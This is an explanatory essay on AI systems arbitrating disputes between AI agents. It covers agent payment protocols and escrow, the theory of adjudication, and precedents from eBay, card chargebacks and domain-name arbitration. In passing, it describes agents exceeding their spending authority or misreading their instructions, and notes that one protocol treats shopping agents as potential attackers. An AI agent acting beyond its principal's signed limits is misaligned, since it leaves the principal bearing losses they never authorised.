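# AI Arbitration of Private Disputes Between Agents

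## What is a dispute between AI agents, and who are its parties?

AI arbitration of private disputes between agents is the use of AI systems to decide disagreements over deals that other AI systems made for people and companies. An agent here is an AI system that acts for someone else, for example by agreeing to terms and making payments. The person or company it acts for is its principal, who supplies the money and bears the legal consequences. Arbitration bodies, payment companies and blockchain projects are building AI arbiters, which decide who gets the money when a deal goes wrong, or draft that decision. One such system could decide far more cases than any judge does, so whether a private arbiter working at that scale starts to hold the power of a court or a regulator matters as much as its accuracy.

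Agents already make many very small purchases. Spark's *x402* reports that by April 2026 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase had counted 165 million payments over x402, a payment protocol for agents that began there. The payments totaled roughly $50 million, or about 30 cents each. Spark is a payments vendor, and the count does not separate real purchases from tests. Still, the small size of the payments explains much of how these disputes differ from ordinary commercial ones.

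### How one agent buys from another

In a fictional example, a retailer wants product data for its online shop. Its agent puts $40 in escrow for 10,000 "clean" product records from a data company, whose own agent handles the sale. The data company's agent delivers 10,000 records, but 1,200 of them are duplicates. The log proves that the records were delivered, but not that they were clean.

The purchase begins when the retailer's agent looks for a seller. A2A (Agent2Agent) is an open protocol through which independent agents find each other and exchange work. Each agent can publish an Agent Card that lists its skills, the interfaces it supports and its security requirements. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) describes the card as a contract for starting an interaction. The retailer's agent might also consult public registries on the Ethereum blockchain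 that follow ERC-8004, a draft standard. These registries record agents' identities, client feedback and the results of outside checks on the agents' work.

Once the retailer's agent has picked a seller, the two agents settle the terms. In A2A, a longer job becomes a "task" with its own identifier, and the seller's agent can pause it to ask for more information or suggest a substitute. In this example, the agents agree on 10,000 clean product records for $40 without specifying what "clean" means.

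AP2, a payment protocol led by Google, produces signed proof that a principal authorised an agent's purchase. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires a human who is present to see and approve the final checkout. If no human is present, the human signs limits in advance, such as allowing the retailer's agent to spend up to $50 on product data, and the agent later signs the particular purchase with its own key. AP2 calls these signed documents mandates. The agent presents one pair to the seller, which checks it against the goods, and another to the company that supplies the payment credential, which checks it against the payment. These checks must run in ordinary deterministic code, because AP2 treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker.

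Payment can go through x402, which lets a web server charge for a resource in the same exchange in which a client requests it. Coinbase's *How it works* describes the sequence. The client requests the resource, the server replies with a price, and the client repeats the request with a signed payment. An intermediary called a facilitator verifies the payment, the server does the work, the facilitator settles the payment, and the server delivers the result. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that a new body to run x402 had begun work, with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe.

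An ordinary x402 payment is final, so the retailer's agent uses a newer option that adds escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the money until the deal is complete or someone has decided the dispute. Here the holder is a smart contract, a blockchain program that holds or moves money when its conditions are met. Under the x402 specification *Scheme: authCapture*, the buyer's authorisation locks the funds and the seller delivers. Someone then either "captures" the money for the seller or "voids" the payment and returns it to the buyer. If nobody acts before a deadline, the buyer can take the money back. After a capture, a refund remains possible for a fixed period. The checkouts described in Coinbase's *Accept x402 payments* already offer this escrow option, with full or partial refunds.

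### What the protocols leave open

The escrow specification defines who may release the money but not on what grounds. One of its listed uses is for a buyer who "needs recourse if the service is unsatisfactory", but it never defines "unsatisfactory". A single blockchain address can capture, void or refund the payment. Reder (2026), in *docs: update authCapture EVM spec*, notes that this address may belong to the facilitator or to a smart contract, such as "an arbiter contract with dispute logic". Whoever writes the contract decides what that logic is. The seller's server names the address in its payment terms, and the buyer's agent accepts it by signing. The seller therefore proposes who will control the disputed money, and a buyer's agent that is acting quickly may not examine the choice closely.

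A smart contract is also limited to the data on its own blockchain. It can read a balance or a deadline there, but it cannot open the retailer's file and look for duplicates. For that it needs an oracle, a mechanism that supplies a smart contract with facts from outside the blockchain. An oracle could report that 10,000 rows arrived, but someone or something would still have to decide whether they were the rows the retailer had paid for.

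Without escrow, the buyer is in a weaker position. Coinbase tells developers that ordinary x402 payments don't allow chargebacks, the reversals a cardholder can seek through a bank, and that this "puts the burden on buyers to choose who they pay". A buyer gets a refund if the seller sends the money back. MPP, a rival protocol from the payment company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, is similar. MPP's *Refunds* explains that the protocol has no dedicated refund protocol, and that in its simplest payment flow a refund is a separate transfer the seller chooses to make.

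AP2 goes further, but only in providing evidence. Its mandates and receipts form a record of what each side saw and signed, and its rules prescribe how to check that nobody has altered them. How to use that record to resolve a dispute is "outside the scope" of the specification. A2A leaves the rules of commerce to optional extensions. The August 2025 draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) does provide for outside checks, in which a checker can examine a finished job and post a score from 0 to 100. But the standard leaves the checkers' incentives and penalties to other systems. It also does not cover payments, so a score of 88 for the retailer's file would not move any money.

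A table by GenLayer, a blockchain project, lists dispute resolution as "not specified" in x402, delegated to outside protocols in ERC-8004 and not defined in A2A. GenLayer sells AI adjudication to fill this gap, so it has an incentive to exaggerate it, but its account of those three protocols matches their documents. It does exaggerate when it makes the same complaint about AP2 and the card companies' agent schemes, because card purchases already have a decision-maker. AP2's earlier version 0.1 deliberately stayed close to the existing card process, in which the network weighs the merchant's evidence against the customer's complaint. The gap is widest where agents pay each other directly in digital currency.

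Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, observe that agent transactions have no standard rules for settlement, and propose some that combine escrow, collateral and insurance. Stone (2026), in *Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol (ADRP)*, proposes a dispute procedure in which an escrow would release, refund or split the money according to the ruling. Stone's protocol is an individual's draft that no standards body has adopted.

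### Four kinds of dispute

Most disputes over agents' deals are about non-delivery, poor quality, unclear terms or an agent that exceeded its authority. Any of these can also involve fraud or stolen accounts, which payment companies already have ways of handling. The important question for an AI arbiter is how much of each dispute a plain program could settle.

| Kind of dispute | Form it could take in the example | What software can check | What needs judgment |
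|---|---|---|---|
| Non-delivery | No file arrives | Whether a file with 10,000 rows arrived before the deadline | Little, unless the two sides' logs conflict |
| Poor quality | 1,200 rows repeat other rows | The number of exact duplicates | Whether near-matches count, and whether 12% is too many |
| Unclear terms | The parties read "clean" differently | Whether the agreement defines the word | What the parties meant by it |
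| Agent exceeding its authority | The agent pays $60 against a limit of $50 | Whether price, seller and date fall within the signed limits | Whether the purchase fits an instruction in everyday language |

Non-delivery is easier to establish for a digital product than for physical goods, where the proof comes from a courier rather than from the transaction itself. However, a web server can log a success after sending an empty file, so a sensible check also covers the file's contents.

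The retailer's complaint about quality depends on what "clean" means. A short script can find the 1,200 duplicates, and nobody disputes that number. The data company can reply that "clean" describes the format of each record, with no broken fields or missing prices, and that it promised 10,000 records and sent 10,000. The retailer will answer that a second copy of a record is worthless to a shop, so it received only 8,800. If the data company is right, it keeps the $40. If the retailer is right, a proportional refund would be $4.80, though the whole $40 might be due if the duplicates made the file unusable. The escrow could carry out any of these results, since Base's *Accept payments*, the documentation of a blockchain that supports such payments, describes capturing all or part of the held funds.

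Better drafting would have made this a mechanical question. If the agents had agreed that no two rows may share a product code, the script's output would have settled whether there was a breach. Hua and colleagues use this idea in their design, where every job starts with a signed agreement that fixes the acceptance criteria and the evaluation procedure. This works poorly for a logo or a market report. It works well for data files, but even then the parties must foresee what could go wrong. Agents can draft long contracts at almost no cost, which may reduce the share of disputes that need judgment, though I don't expect such disputes to disappear.

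Disputes over authority split in the same way. Version 0.1 of AP2 gives the example of a user who tells an agent to buy two concert tickets for at most $1,000, as close to the main stage as possible. Any program can compare the price with the budget. But if the seller has three sets of seats that might qualify, the instruction does not settle which to buy, and the seller may either bring the user back to choose or fill the order with the cheapest. The evidence can also be misleading, because the document that the user signs contains the agent's paraphrase of the request. If the agent misunderstood the request and the user approved the paraphrase without reading it carefully, the signed record presents the mistake as the user's wish.

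### The parties are the principals

An agent cannot be a party to a lawsuit because it has no legal personality, meaning that the law does not recognise it as someone who can own property, owe a debt or sue. Xu (2026) would like agents to become independent economic actors, but concedes in *The Agent Economy* that today they cannot make binding agreements without a legal entity to sponsor them. The dispute over the records is therefore between the retailer and the data company, whatever their agents wrote to each other. Contract law in many countries already accepts that software can conclude a deal for the person who uses it.

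Protocol designers mostly assume the same. Version 0.1 of AP2 aims to place accountability on "a real-world entity" in the vast majority of cases, meaning the user, the merchant or the issuer of the payment card. It makes an exception where an agent's own crucial decision was wrong, but an agent has nothing to pay with, so some company or person behind it would have to pay. The September version of Stone's proposal, posted as the IETF's *ADRP* (2026), lets an agent flag that something looks wrong, but the flag lapses unless the principal confirms it. Only the principal can file a binding dispute, and must pay a fee to do so.

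It is less clear which principal pays when an agent has ignored its instructions. The retailer might owe the data company the full price and then have a claim against the firm that supplied the faulty agent, which would be a separate dispute under a separate contract. *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, by the lawyers Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues, lists the user, the developer, the bank or payment processor offering the agent, and the merchant as parties that might bear the loss, and finds no clear answer in United States law. Federal rules on electronic transfers protect consumers against unauthorised payments, but they leave open what happens when a consumer gives an AI agent access to an account and the agent then disobeys. They also do not cover payments that run purely on cryptocurrency networks. AP2's signed mandates might help prove what the user authorised, but no court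 has yet tested them.

### Why these disputes rarely reach a court

The retailer could in principle sue, but an hour of a lawyer's time would cost more than the $4.80 realistically at stake, or even the $40 maximum. For an average x402 payment of 30 cents, just having a person read the complaint would cost more than the sum in dispute. Xu makes this point about supervision generally, arguing that human oversight of a transaction worth a fraction of a cent costs far more than the transaction itself.

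If the data company is in another country, the retailer also has the expense of working out which country's courts can hear the case and whether a judgment from one would have any effect in the other. It may not even know whom to sue. An agent's entry in the ERC-8004 registry is a number, a web domain and a blockchain address, and the draft leaves users to verify that the domain belongs to the agent. None of this has to reveal a company's legal name. x402 payments also settle in about a second, and by the time a person at the retailer notices the duplicates, its agent may have loaded the records into the shop and bought another batch.

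The usual private alternative is arbitration, a binding decision by a third party whose authority comes from the parties' agreement. The arbitrator's final decision is called an award, and courts will normally enforce it if the loser does not pay. A human arbitrator's fee makes conventional arbitration no more practical than a lawsuit for a $40 dispute. An AI arbiter could lower the cost of a decision to near the cost of the payment itself. Because the escrow already holds the money, whoever controls its release can carry out the decision at once, without a court.

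## What separates an arbitrator from a court?

An arbitrator and a judge can do the same work. If the retailer took its complaint about the 1,200 duplicate records to either one, they would read the agents' agreement, look at the file, hear both companies and decide what "clean" meant. Lawyers call this adjudication, which means deciding a dispute by hearing each side's proofs and arguments and applying a standard. Since arbitrators and judges both do this, the difference between them must lie in the power behind the decision.

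### Deciding by proofs and arguments

The best-known account of adjudication is *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. It compares the ways people take part in decisions that affect them. Voters vote, buyers and sellers bargain, and the parties to an adjudication present proofs and reasoned arguments to someone who has to listen. Fuller thought the other features of judging followed from this one, including two requirements that don't apply to elections or bargains. The person weighing both sides' arguments has to be impartial, and the decision has to be one that reasons can support, because otherwise the arguments would be pointless.

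On this view, job titles make no difference. Fuller classed arbitration boards with courts but left out the judge at a livestock fair, who may let a farmer argue for a cow but has no duty to. The same distinction applies to automated systems. A script that counts duplicate rows and releases the escrow is like the livestock judge, because it isn't required to hear arguments. A system that asks both companies what they understood by "clean", and has to answer their arguments, is at least attempting adjudication.

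Fuller also argued that adjudication handles "polycentric" problems badly. These problems have many centres, and each part of the solution changes the right solution to the rest. For example, a Mrs Timken left her paintings to two museums "in equal shares". If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so there is no single issue for the lawyers to argue. Courts would have more trouble still if they had to set every wage and price. A rise in the price of aluminium changes the demand for dozens of other materials, and a three-cent rise affects different people from a four-cent rise, so the court could not identify the parties. Fuller thought such problems should be left to managers or settled by bargaining.

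An ordinary lawsuit can hide a problem of this kind. Suppose a court finds a railway negligent because it built no underpass at one crossing. If that crossing is like all the others, the railway may have to build underpasses along the whole line, and accidents during construction could kill more people than the crossings would. But only the railway and one injured person were in court. Fuller believed courts could cope if they read their precedents flexibly and reworked them as unforeseen problems came up. The meaning of "clean" is a small question in one contract, but it becomes a polycentric one if a single arbiter hears most complaints about data files, because its answer then affects what every seller has to check and charge.

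### Four procedures compared

Arbitration is one of several private procedures, and not all of them end in a decision. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency that runs a centre for commercial disputes, offers mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parties to settle but cannot impose anything. It also offers expert determination, in which the parties ask a chosen expert to settle a factual or technical point, such as how many of the 10,000 records are duplicates. The expert's answer binds them but is not an award. WIPO's *What is Expert Determination* notes that a party can withdraw on its own from mediation but not from expert determination. WIPO's *Alternative Dispute Resolution* describes the centre's procedures as confidential, whereas courts normally sit in public.

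| Procedure | Source of authority | Binding force | Review | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | The parties' agreement | None until they settle; the settlement is then a contract | A court can hear a dispute about the settlement | Usually private |
| Expert determination | The parties' agreement | Binds as a contract does, unless they agree otherwise | A court can hear a contract claim, usually on narrow grounds | Usually private |
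| Arbitration | The parties' agreement | Binds as an award, which courts normally enforce | A court can set the award aside, or annul it, on a few listed grounds | Usually private |
| Court | Public law, whether or not the defendant agrees | Binds as a judgment, which the state enforces | A higher court can usually hear an appeal | Usually public |

Arbitration relies on courts to hold a reluctant party to the arbitration clause, make the loser pay, and annul the award if something went badly wrong.

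### From consent to office

The political scientist Martin Shapiro's book *Courts* (1981) traces judging to two people who cannot settle a quarrel and turn to a third. *Judicialization and the Construction of Governance* (Stone Sweet, 1999) builds on Shapiro and distinguishes two forms of this three-person arrangement, or triad. In a consensual triad, both disputants choose the third person, as villagers do when they go to a chief, and their choice gives that person authority. In a compulsory triad, of which courts are the standard example, one disputant can start the process against the other's will. The judge's authority then comes from the post and not from the parties' choice, or, in the phrase Stone Sweet takes from Shapiro, "office replaces delegation." Law also partly takes the place of consent, because a loser who chose neither the judge nor the rule can at least see that the rule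 existed before the quarrel.

The third person in a consensual triad has an awkward job because both sides come expecting neutrality and then one of them loses. Stone Sweet describes two ways to cope with this. The third person can point to existing rules or look for a result that both sides will tolerate, often a partial victory for each. An arbitrator who needs the loser to comply has good reason to look for such a result. Escrow removes that reason, because the $40 moves whether or not the loser accepts the ruling. The arbiter then only has to consider whether anyone will choose it again.

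European Union law also distinguishes tribunals by the source of their authority. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrators Judges or Not* (2009) describes *Nordsee*, a 1982 case about which bodies may refer questions of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that a tribunal based only on the parties' agreement is private and may not refer questions. It later held that a Portuguese tax tribunal could, although that tribunal was called arbitral. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *What Can We Infer from the Ascendi Case* (2014) explains that the tribunal met all of the court's conditions: it was established by law, was permanent and independent, had compulsory jurisdiction, heard both sides, and applied rules of law.

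### Who makes the rules

A court settles disputes, and when it explains a result, it also creates a rule that helps people outside the case predict how similar disputes will end. Landes and Posner (1978) distinguished these two services in *Adjudication as a Private Good*, where they asked whether a free market could supply judging. Either service can exist without the other, since a jury's verdict settles a case without creating a precedent and a legislature makes rules without settling cases.

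A market could do well at settling disputes. People would offer themselves as judges, and anyone with a reputation for bias would get no work, because one side would always refuse them. It is harder to get an unwilling party to take part, since someone who expects to lose can reject every judge proposed. An arbitration clause solves this by setting out how the arbitrator will be chosen before there is a dispute. But it helps only people who already have a contract, and it works largely because public courts enforce it.

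Close-knit groups can enforce judgments without a state. Landes and Posner's example is the Yurok of California, who had no government. Each side in a Yurok dispute hired two to four go-betweens, called crossers, who collected evidence and gave judgment. A loser who did not pay became the winner's wage slave, and anyone could lawfully kill a loser who refused that too. Stock exchanges and religious communities have used a milder sanction, the threat of expulsion.

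Markets have a harder time supplying rules. A private judge who writes a careful opinion helps future disputants and rival judges, none of whom pay for it. The opinion may even reduce the judge's business, because people who know how a case would end have less reason to bring it. Landes and Posner considered whether private judges might publish opinions anyway, to advertise their competence. They found that the American Arbitration Association, a large provider, did not, and they knew of no other group that did. Arbitrators today often give reasons, especially in international cases, but most stay private. General commercial arbitrators mostly take their rules from public law, which taxpayers have already paid for.

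Competition can also favour the wrong rules. Suppose the best rule for society makes aeroplane owners pay for all the damage from sonic booms. No owner would agree to a judge known to apply it, so that judge would never hear such a case. Landes and Posner thought the problem would disappear if the parties agreed in advance on a judge and a known set of rules. That is less reassuring when one side chooses the arbiter, as the seller does in the x402 escrow scheme. A data seller has little reason to name an arbiter that treats duplicates as a breach. Buyers' agents could object, since software can check an arbiter's record much faster than a shopper can read the small print. Whether they do depends on who builds them and whether such records exist.

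The economics of making rules may also be different for a large AI arbiter. Landes and Posner noted that trade associations are an exception to the shortage of private rules. An association can charge its members for making rules, and its arbitrators follow earlier decisions. An AI company that heard most of the disputes in one market would be in a similar position. Its system could write reasons for its decisions at almost no cost, and the company would gain from clearer rules if they made the market more attractive. Even without written reasons, a model running on the same instructions would probably treat the next file of duplicates much as it treated the last, and sellers would learn what to expect.

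English judges took part of their pay from litigants' fees until 1825. Landes and Posner argued that this gives a judge who makes rules an incentive to write confusing ones, because confusion brings in more cases. They saw no such problem with paying arbitrators by the case, since arbitrators made no rules. A company that charged by the case for AI arbitration would have the same incentive as the English judges if its rulings also guided later deals.

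### What the public loses

Landes and Posner treat precedent as a product that a market will undersupply. The Yale law professor Owen Fiss sees interpreting the law as the main purpose of courts. His *Against Settlement* (1984) attacked the movement to resolve more lawsuits by agreement, especially its picture of a lawsuit as a quarrel between two neighbours who ask a stranger for help. He cited Shapiro's book as one version of that picture.

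Many lawsuits are very different. An injured worker who sues a large company may know less about the likely result, need the money at once and be unable to pay for a trial, so the settlement partly reflects who is richer. Consent can also be doubtful, as when a lawyer or insurer settles for its own reasons on terms the client would have refused. An agent that accepts an arbitration clause in the second before a payment raises a similar doubt.

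Fiss's larger objection is that judges have nothing to interpret when a case settles. In his view, they are public officials whose power comes from public law, and their job is to interpret the values in constitutions and statutes and give them force. Fiss did not want to force anyone to litigate, but he wanted people to recognise that parties can make peace "while leaving justice undone".

Some of these objections are weaker against arbitration because it ends in a decision. An arbitrator can question witnesses and make up for a party's poor presentation, as Fiss expected a good judge to do. But an arbitrator is still a stranger whom the parties chose and paid, and has no duty to develop the law for everyone else.

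Defenders of private ordering see that as an advantage. Caplan and Stringham argue that private tribunals could take over much of the courts' work if the courts stopped overruling binding arbitration agreements, and that competition would lead the tribunals to provide what customers want. Ware (2013), in *Is Adjudication a Public Good*, points out that litigants' fees pay only part of the courts' costs and taxpayers pay the rest. Ware presents arbitration as the private alternative to overcrowded courts.

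The defenders have the better case on a $40 dispute over product records. No court would have heard it, so the public loses no interpretation of the law when a private arbiter decides it. Fiss's argument becomes stronger as the number of cases grows. If one arbiter decides 100,000 disputes about the same standard contract, it may in effect decide whether a common term is fair without a judge ever looking at it. Cohen (2009), in *Revisiting Against Settlement*, reads Fiss as defending a public morality against market thinking, and argues that this makes it less clear which institution to prefer. A court can neglect public values, and a private body can sometimes serve them. It makes more sense to look at how much power a decision-maker has than at whether it calls itself a court.

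### Five tests for court-like power

These accounts suggest five questions to ask about any private decision-maker:

1. Does it have authority over people who did not agree to it? This is Shapiro's step from consent to office.
2. Does it have its own means of compulsion? Arbitrators normally borrow the state's, but the Yurok and the stock exchanges show that a group can have its own.
3. Do its rulings bind later parties? This is the service that Landes and Posner thought private judges would rarely supply.
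4. Are people unable to leave and unable to get an outside review? Competition between judges keeps them honest only if the parties can go elsewhere, and a court can correct an award only if it is allowed to look.
5. Do its decisions settle the rights of third parties, or public questions? Fuller's railway crossing and Fiss's public values both raise this concern.

All five tests are matters of degree, and meeting one does not make a body a court. The tests also leave out fairness. A private body could hold all these powers without giving anyone a hearing, which would make it more dangerous than a court.

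An ordinary human arbitrator might be a retired judge who hears a $400,000 dispute between the retailer and the data company. Both companies signed the arbitration clause. If the loser refuses to pay, the arbitrator cannot force it to, and the winner has to take the award to a court. The next arbitrator does not have to follow the award and will probably never see it. The result on the fourth test is more mixed. Neither company can withdraw partway through, and a court will not usually rehear the facts. But a court can annul an award after an unfair hearing, and both companies can choose someone else for their next contract. The award does not bind the data company's other customers. Arbitrators do sometimes decide questions of public importance, such as whether a contract breaks competition law, so the fifth test is the one an ordinary arbitrator is most likely to meet in part.

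Human arbitrators can hold much more power than this when a powerful organisation backs them. *Football* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes how the Belgian club RFC Seraing sold part of the economic rights in some of its players to an investment company. FIFA, football's world governing body, prohibits such deals, so it fined the club and barred it from registering new players for several periods. The Court of Arbitration for Sport in Switzerland upheld the fine but shortened the ban, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court dismissed the club's challenge. Belgian courts then refused to reconsider whether FIFA's rules broke EU law, because they regarded the arbitration award as final.

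The full judgment in *Royal Football Club Seraing* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) reads almost as if the court were applying the five tests. The club had formally accepted arbitration, but the judges held that FIFA had in reality imposed it, since a club that wants to play professional football has to accept FIFA's rules. FIFA could enforce the result by stopping the club from registering new players. Its statutes largely barred clubs from going to ordinary courts, and the Swiss court that checked awards against public policy did not treat competition law as part of that policy. In the club's separate claim against the Belgian football association, which took no part in the arbitration, the Belgian appeal court even presumed from the award that FIFA's rules were lawful and left the club to prove otherwise.

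The judges allowed imposed arbitration, accepting that a sport may have good reason to want uniform decisions. But they required national courts to be able to examine in depth whether such an award respects the basic rules of EU law, and to disregard any rule that prevents them from doing so. Courts need more power to check an award when people had less choice about the arbitrator.

If two companies pick an AI arbiter for one contract and give it no control over their money, it has no more power than the retired judge. Control of an escrow would let it compel them, but a human with the same control could do that too. AI changes how many cases one arbitrator can hear. A human can hear only so many disputes a year, so a market needs many arbitrators, who will disagree with one another and compete for work. A single AI system could hear all of the disputes, and if payment companies made it the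 default, buyers and sellers could find it as hard to avoid as football clubs find FIFA's arbitrators.

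## What has online dispute resolution shown so far?

Online dispute resolution means settling disputes through a website or software, with or without a human decision-maker. Companies were settling tens of millions of disputes this way before language models existed. They used software with forms, deadlines and fixed rules, and staff handled the disputes it didn't settle. Some of these systems have run for more than twenty years, long enough to see which of them acquired the powers of a court.

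### How eBay settled disputes without judges

In March 1999 the auction site eBay linked to an experimental mediation service run by Professor Ethan Katsh of the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The service received about 200 disputes in two weeks. Katsh recalls in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)* that nobody had handled so many online before.

Katsh and Janet Rifkin later gave the field one of its central ideas in their 2001 book *Online Dispute Resolution*. A mediation normally has three parties, the two disputants and a neutral person, and they described technology as a "fourth party" with its own role, separate from the neutral's. *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (Rule, 2017) describes how eBay applied this idea. Colin Rule joined the company in 2003 to build its in-house system, and decided that software would assist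 the parties and people would step in only in exceptional cases.

eBay had little choice. Only about 1% of purchases went wrong, but that came to more than 60 million disputes a year, and Rule reckoned that even 1,000 skilled mediators could not have kept up. The average dispute was over about $100, so charging for the service was no answer either. Few people will pay $50 to resolve a $50 dispute. eBay bore the cost itself because its own analysis found that the system paid for itself, through fewer calls to customer service and more buying and selling.

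A buyer whose laptop arrived broken picked the problem from a series of forms, and eBay's software wrote the opening message. The buyer could not write it because Rule's team had found that an angry first message usually led to an angry exchange. The seller, who had a reputation to protect, could write freely. The two sides then negotiated through the site. If they could not agree, either could move the case to the last stage, where eBay or its payment company PayPal decided it.

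Software has also decided some eBay UK disputes. eBay confirmed to the trade site ChannelX that algorithms handled cases meeting specific criteria (*Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes*, 2015). ChannelX did not object to this where, for example, the seller had no tracking record for the delivery, but it wanted human judgment in unclear cases.

eBay's process for unpaid items used almost no staff. A seller reported that a winning bidder had not paid, and the bidder had seven days to reply. The seller could then close the discussion and give the bidder a "strike", and eBay automatically suspended bidders who got too many strikes in a short period. Bidders could appeal, but they didn't know that eBay granted every first appeal automatically and that a person read only second appeals. Because 98% of appeals were first appeals, staff reviewed only a few thousand of the millions of cases each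 year.

According to slides held by the National Archives from Rule, who built the system, software alone resolved 90% of all eBay disputes. Most cases ended amicably. The software mainly helped people settle without a judgment, so the 90% figure is not the share of disputes it judged.

eBay also used its disputes to change how people traded. Buyers and sellers often quarrelled over who should pay to return an item. Rule's team had the listing form changed so that sellers could state their return terms in detail, and made those terms more prominent to buyers. Filings about returns fell by almost 30% in the next quarter. This was a sensible change, but it was also a regulator's kind of power. A judge who hears the same tenancy dispute every week cannot rewrite the standard lease. eBay could, and it also set the fees, ranked the listings and suspended accounts, which is why users rarely saw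 it as impartial. Rule's team thought of its work as building "a civil justice system for an online country".

### Chargebacks, and who answers for an agent

Card payments have an older procedure, the chargeback. Suppose the retailer's agent had paid its $40 for the product records by Visa card. The retailer would complain to the bank that issued the card. According to guidelines Visa published for merchants in 2024, that bank then decides whether the complaint fits one of Visa's listed conditions, such as goods "not as described". If it does, the bank sends the transaction back to the data company's bank, which takes the disputed sum from the data company's account. The data company can accept this or answer with evidence. If the data company's account is empty, its bank bears the loss.

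When a buyer and seller disagree over a card payment, their banks take the dispute to the card network. In Mastercard's *Dispute Resolution Cycle*, the chargeback takes funds from the seller's bank, the seller's response returns them, and Mastercard decides who pays if the banks still disagree. Visa relies more on software. Stripe's *Chargeback arbitration* explains that when the buyer's bank rejects the seller's evidence, Visa issues an automated decision, which the seller's side can contest only under certain conditions.

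Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35% more than in 2019 (Visa, 2026). It is now introducing AI tools for both sides, including one that writes sellers' responses and another that summarises sellers' documents for the buyer's bank. As a result, a bank employee may soon decide a case after reading an AI summary of a response that was also written by AI.

Purchases by agents fit this procedure badly. Fraud cases are decided by whether the cardholder authorised the payment. If the cardholder did not authorise an online payment, the seller usually bears the loss, unless the buyer's bank authenticated the cardholder at checkout, in which case the bank does. But Umoh's *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?* gives the example of an agent that stays within its budget and books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date. Nobody stole the card, and the airline supplied what the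 agent ordered.

Visa has put this loss on the cardholder. Its rules have covered agent payments since April 2026, and according to Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), the October edition makes cardholders responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if they had made the payment themselves. Chargeflow, which sells chargeback services to merchants, notes that Visa has not created a separate procedure for disputes over agents. A cardholder can still complain that goods were not as described, and the rules do not specify how much weight a bank should give the new provision. In *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, the law firm FBT Gibbons found nothing about agents in Mastercard's public transaction rules, because Mastercard deals with them through product programmes such as Agent Pay. American Express, by contrast with Visa, announced in April that it would protect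 eligible cardholders from a registered agent's mistakes.

Banks are setting their own terms for AI agents. Wells Fargo now tells customers they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026). JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with card details customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026).

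Within a year, a handful of companies began to allocate the cost of agents' mistakes among millions of people. FBT Gibbons expects private choices like these to govern agent payments long before a court or legislature does. Consumer law still limits what the networks can do. Customers can also choose another card, and the difference between Visa and American Express gives them some reason to. Sellers have less choice, because refusing Visa means turning away everyone who carries it.

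### The European platform that nobody had to answer

The European Union tried public online dispute resolution through a 2013 regulation, which created a platform where consumers could complain about purchases from traders anywhere in the EU. The platform invited the two sides to agree on an approved dispute body and, if they did, passed the case to it. It did not decide cases itself.

Few complaints submitted to the EU's Online Dispute Resolution (ODR) platform led to a case. CMS's *The ODR platform is closing* reports millions of visitors a year but few formal complaints. Bird & Bird's *The End of the European Online Dispute Resolution Platform* says traders replied positively to 2% of complaints, or about 200 a year across the EU. Wolters Kluwer's *End of an Era* gives the same figures for complaints that went on to a dispute body. On either account, roughly 10,000 complaints a year led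 to about 200 cases. The EU stopped accepting complaints on 20 March 2025 and closed the platform on 20 July.

Low awareness may have played a part, but traders also had little reason to reply. eBay could suspend a seller who ignored a complaint, and a card network can take the money back before hearing the seller's side. The European platform had no control over accounts or funds. There was no danger of it becoming a private court, but it was also almost useless to consumers. Any limits on an AI arbiter's power therefore have to leave it enough to make the other side respond.

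### Domain names: the clearest test

The Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) is the closest thing to a private court for the whole internet. It deals with cybersquatting, in which someone registers a web address containing another company's trademark, often to sell it to the company or to mislead its customers. Without the policy, the company might have to sue an unknown person in a distant country. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, adopted the policy in 1999.

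Nobody can register a .com address without accepting the UDRP, because ICANN requires the companies that sell such addresses, called registrars, to include it in their contracts. A trademark owner who wants to complain pays a fee and picks one of several approved dispute providers, the busiest of which is WIPO. The provider appoints a panel of one or three people, who normally decide on written arguments alone. The complainant has to prove three things:

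- the address is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark;
- the registrant has no right or legitimate interest in the address;
- the registrant registered it and is using it in bad faith.

A panel can cancel the address or transfer it to the complainant, but cannot award damages. The registrar then waits ten business days and, unless the registrant has filed a lawsuit, carries out the decision without the complainant having to ask a court to enforce it.

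In practice, panels follow earlier panels, though the policy does not require them to. Providers publish the decisions, and WIPO keeps a digest of how most panels have answered recurring questions, which later panels cite. Rule calls the process precedent-based. Private panelists built up a detailed body of rules within a few years, although Landes and Posner had doubted that private judges would produce rules for others to use. It probably helped that every panel was interpreting the same short text and that publication did not depend on each panelist's willingness to publish.

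WIPO's caseload of domain disputes is large for a private tribunal but far smaller than eBay's. Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026) reports 6,282 cases in 2025, slightly more than the 6,192 in 2023. WIPO has resolved more than 80,000 cases over 25 years.

Complainants win most UDRP cases. DomainGang's *#WIPO press release claims all #UDRP filings are about #cybersquatting* reproduces outcomes up to November 2020: 34,104 transfers, 587 cancellations and 3,912 denials. Complainants therefore won about 90% of decided cases. Another 10,167 cases ended without a decision, and the blog counts these against the complainants, though some will have been settlements. The 90% rate does not prove bias, because trademark owners can choose to file only strong cases and many registrants never reply.

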